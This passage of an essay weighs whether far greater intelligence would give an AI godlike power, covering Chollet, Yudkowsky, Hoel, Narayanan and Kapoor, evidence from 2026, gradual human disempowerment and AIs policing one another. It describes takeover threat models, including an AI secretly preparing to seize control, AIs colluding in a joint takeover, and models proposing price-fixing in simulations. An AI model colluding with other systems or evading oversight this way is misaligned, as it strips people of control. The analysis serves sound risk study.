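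Chollet also asks why the people with the highest IQs don't run the world. If intelligence were decisive, he thinks, they would solve problems everyone else considered impossible and gain exceptional control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all nearly the same. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that people would fail too.

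Yudkowsky is right that differences between people don't show what a very different mind could do. But the comparison with chimpanzees also supports Chollet. People had much the same brains 10,000 years ago, when they had no writing or metal tools. Better brains made rockets possible, but building one also took thousands of years of accumulated knowledge and industry. An AI could acquire the knowledge in an afternoon by reading, but it would not acquire the industry that way.

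Chollet therefore claims that civilisation improves itself, rather than any individual doing so. No single person could build an AI more intelligent than themselves, and he expects no single AI could either. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part soon makes another the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky replies that groups of people are very inefficient. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. A thousand people working together are evidently much less than a thousand times as capable as one person, largely because they can communicate only by talking and writing. Yudkowsky also guesses that if researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but had to wait for their computers, AI progress might speed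 up 50-fold, which is still a very large effect despite severe bottlenecks.

Other writers go further than Chollet and include an agent's surroundings in their definition of intelligence. Jaegle (2022), a researcher at DeepMind, argues that the ability to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl describes superintelligence as a collective system that has existed for thousands of years. These definitions may well be better than the usual ones, but they don't put a limit on AI. If laboratories and armies count as part of a system's intelligence, an AI's limits depend on whether it can get hold of them.

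### No free lunch, and no single scale

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has a more mathematical objection. His essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, starts from David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem implies that no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

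Coins make the theorem easier to understand. Suppose that every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads, so no clever method can beat guessing. But nobody who saw a real coin land heads a thousand times would bet on tails. Yudkowsky uses a rule devised in the 18th century to show how a predictor can take advantage of this. After M heads and N tails, it estimates the chance of heads as:

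(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for any fixed bias, even if the predictor doesn't know the bias in advance. If the coin turns out to be fair, the estimate settles near 50%, and the predictor does only slightly worse than if it had assumed a fair coin from the start. The real world is full of such patterns, and a mind that can recognise more of them has an advantage almost everywhere.

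Hoel knows that the theorem gives every problem equal weight, so he relies on a looser principle. Evolution has never produced an organism that is best everywhere, because adapting to one environment usually makes an organism less fit for another. Such a creature would have to breed faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks that minds face the same trade-offs, and that no single network could therefore play perfect Go, tell a funny story, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

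One of Hoel's readers replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite the theorem. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and people may be a long way from it. An AI can also use specialist programs, as an accountant uses a spreadsheet, and it only has to outperform people to count as superintelligent. Hoel later added that individual AI agents had become good at many tasks and that he now expected human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still considers true superintelligence impossible.

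Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, claims in a passage Hoel quotes that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Suppose a person scores 7 for reasoning and 4 for dexterity. Kelly is right about a machine that scores 9 and 2, because whether it is smarter overall depends on how much we value each skill. But a machine that scores 9 and 5 is ahead however we weight the scores, and Bostrom's definition requires something close to this.

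An AI with uneven abilities could also be dangerous if it excelled at the ones that matter in a conflict. Octopuses can breathe underwater and change colour, which people can't, but only people have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky doesn't mind whether anyone calls this difference a gap in intelligence.

### Power held by institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become extremely capable but deny that this would make it powerful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people gained this power mainly through tools, not better brains, and that AI is another tool, so an AI should be compared with trained people who also use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mostly with people and organisations, whose work would increasingly be supervising AI.

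They also doubt that AI could far outperform people at many tasks. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from those limited by knowledge, such as medical research, and those with intrinsic limits, such as writing. Computing power helps enormously with chess, but much less if nobody has done the necessary experiment or if a piece of writing is already about as clear as it can be. A follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, repeats two testable predictions, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

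If the persuasion forecast is correct, Bostrom's AI would lack one of the skills it needs most. But an AI wouldn't have to persuade people to act against their own interests if it could offer them a good deal, as Cortés did.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a time when AI is much stronger. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of automated AI research seriously. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly society changes. AI may discover drugs much faster, for example, but rewriting its own code won't shorten clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to check that a drug is safe.

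Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) takes a similar view, even though its writer expects AI to outsmart people soon. The article argues that anything people have to do will remain slow, and points out that the physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider.

Governments can also switch an AI off, at least for now. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. The models' capabilities gave them no way to prevent this. The shutdown worked because the company obeyed and the models ran on computers it controlled. Nobody could recall a model this way after thousands of people had downloaded it.

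The argument from institutions has two weaknesses. First, rules slow down an AI only if it, or whoever uses it, follows them. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine, but a hacker can break into a hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Second, people can remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, and ask how drug testing could become faster. If the reforms succeed, AI will do more good sooner, but people will be less able to rely on institutional delays to limit its power.

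A reply to *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a president may have great authority but little idea of what physics and technology would let him do with it. An intelligent adviser could make that authority far more powerful, which is one reason people in authority might want one.

### What 2026 has tested

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can go well beyond human experts. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. A month earlier it had proved the unique games conjecture. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. It's now hard to believe that the best human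 mathematicians were anywhere near the limit of what a mind can do.

People who expect godlike AI can reasonably ask why science, strategy and engineering should be different from mathematics. Sceptics can answer that mathematics, like chess, needs no laboratory, supplier or permit, and that a computer can check a proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

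AI's abilities also remain uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

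A machine that settles a 167-year-old conjecture but misreads a simple picture is a strong illustration of Kelly's point. The exam result is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. An AI that misreads pictures could also still write malicious code or plan a campaign. Unreliability is a more important weakness than poor vision, because a long plan gives the AI many chances to make a mistake.

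The economy has changed much less than mathematics. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Sceptics expected this combination of rapid progress in AI and slow change everywhere else. Those who expect an explosion reply that companies have had little time to adopt the newest models, and that factories and robots come later in their forecasts. Unemployment is also a poor measure of power. It could stay low while AI took over the most important decisions in every firm, and it would not reveal an AI secretly preparing to seize control.

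The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against the views that human experts were close to the ceiling and that superhuman ability in one field would quickly bring control over others. It doesn't show whether much broader ability would. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter that a new breakthrough shouldn't make people more sceptical of their view, since they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. So more proofs would not change their minds, but a sudden speed-up in medicine, construction or government should. *AI is not normal technology* agrees with them that adoption is slow where safety matters, but expects AI to transform human life more than any earlier technology.

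### Power that people give away

An AI might never have to seize power if competing organisations kept handing it over. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people could transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose influence, and finally have no realistic way to regain it. They call this outcome permanent human disempowerment, and note that people could live in comfort throughout the process.

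Competition could push organisations to hand decisions over to AI even if nobody wanted the result. Suppose that an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day for a firm and that a person can properly check 100, so the firm needs 100 checkers. A rival that stops checking saves 100 salaries and answers its customers sooner. If the rival's AI rarely makes serious mistakes, the first firm will struggle to justify the expense of checking. If organisations handed over a fifth of their remaining decisions each year, people would make only 11% of them after ten years and about 1% after twenty, though no single year's change would look like a takeover.

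Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that something like this has already begun. They consider some advanced AI systems to be centres of power in practice, because these systems shape what people know and coordinate what people do on a huge scale. This influence is real but falls well short of control, as the order to Anthropic showed.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't disempower anyone. People keep control if they can still overrule an AI, replace it with another or do the work without it. A company that uses AI to write advertisements could go back to copywriters next week, but a country that had let AI run its payments, power grid and air defence for 20 years might have nobody left who knew how to run them. Such dependence seems a more likely way for AI to gain great power than a secret plot, since it requires no deception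 and no sudden leap in ability.

Far greater intelligence would not automatically make an AI godlike. If power were spread among thousands of systems with different owners and instructions, the result would resemble today's economy more than a singleton. It would come closer to Bostrom's scenario only if those systems began to act together.

### Would rival AIs check one another?

In a talk at Stanford in 2007, Omohundro proposed having AIs police one another, according to a transcript in the comments on Grace's guide. People would think too slowly to monitor advanced AIs, he said, but other AIs could do it. He imagined a large community of AIs and people under a kind of constitution, in which every member had an interest in stopping lawbreakers.

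This could work if the AIs were about equally powerful and wanted different things. An AI that tried to take everything would threaten all the others, and a conspiracy among many of them would be hard to sustain. If ten AIs considered a joint takeover and each had an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all ten would join would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 50 AIs, it would be about 0.5%. People could lower the odds further by rewarding any AI that reported the others. The vending-machine simulations suggest that such agreements are fragile at present, since the competing models proposed price-fixing and then undercut one another.

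The calculation fails if the AIs are copies of the same model, because copies share blind spots, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive did. The chance of all 50 joining in could then be close to 90% rather than 0.5%. A world with three or four leading developers might therefore have millions of AIs but only three or four independent judgements. A check by another company's model is more useful than a hundred checks by copies, though rival models also learn from much of the same data.

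Rivalry also won't help if one AI is too far ahead. In the bottom row of the earlier table, a rival six months behind would have a sixty-fourth of the leader's ability, and several such rivals together might not be able to stop it. They would have to know about the lead and act while it was still small.

Even a stable balance among AIs might do little to protect people. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept each other from ruling the world, but many smaller countries had little say in what either did to them. AIs that restrained one another could agree to divide up resources at humanity's expense, which would be less risky for them than fighting. People would be safer if each AI needed something only humans could provide, or if people could still replace the AIs that ran their armies, banks and power stations.
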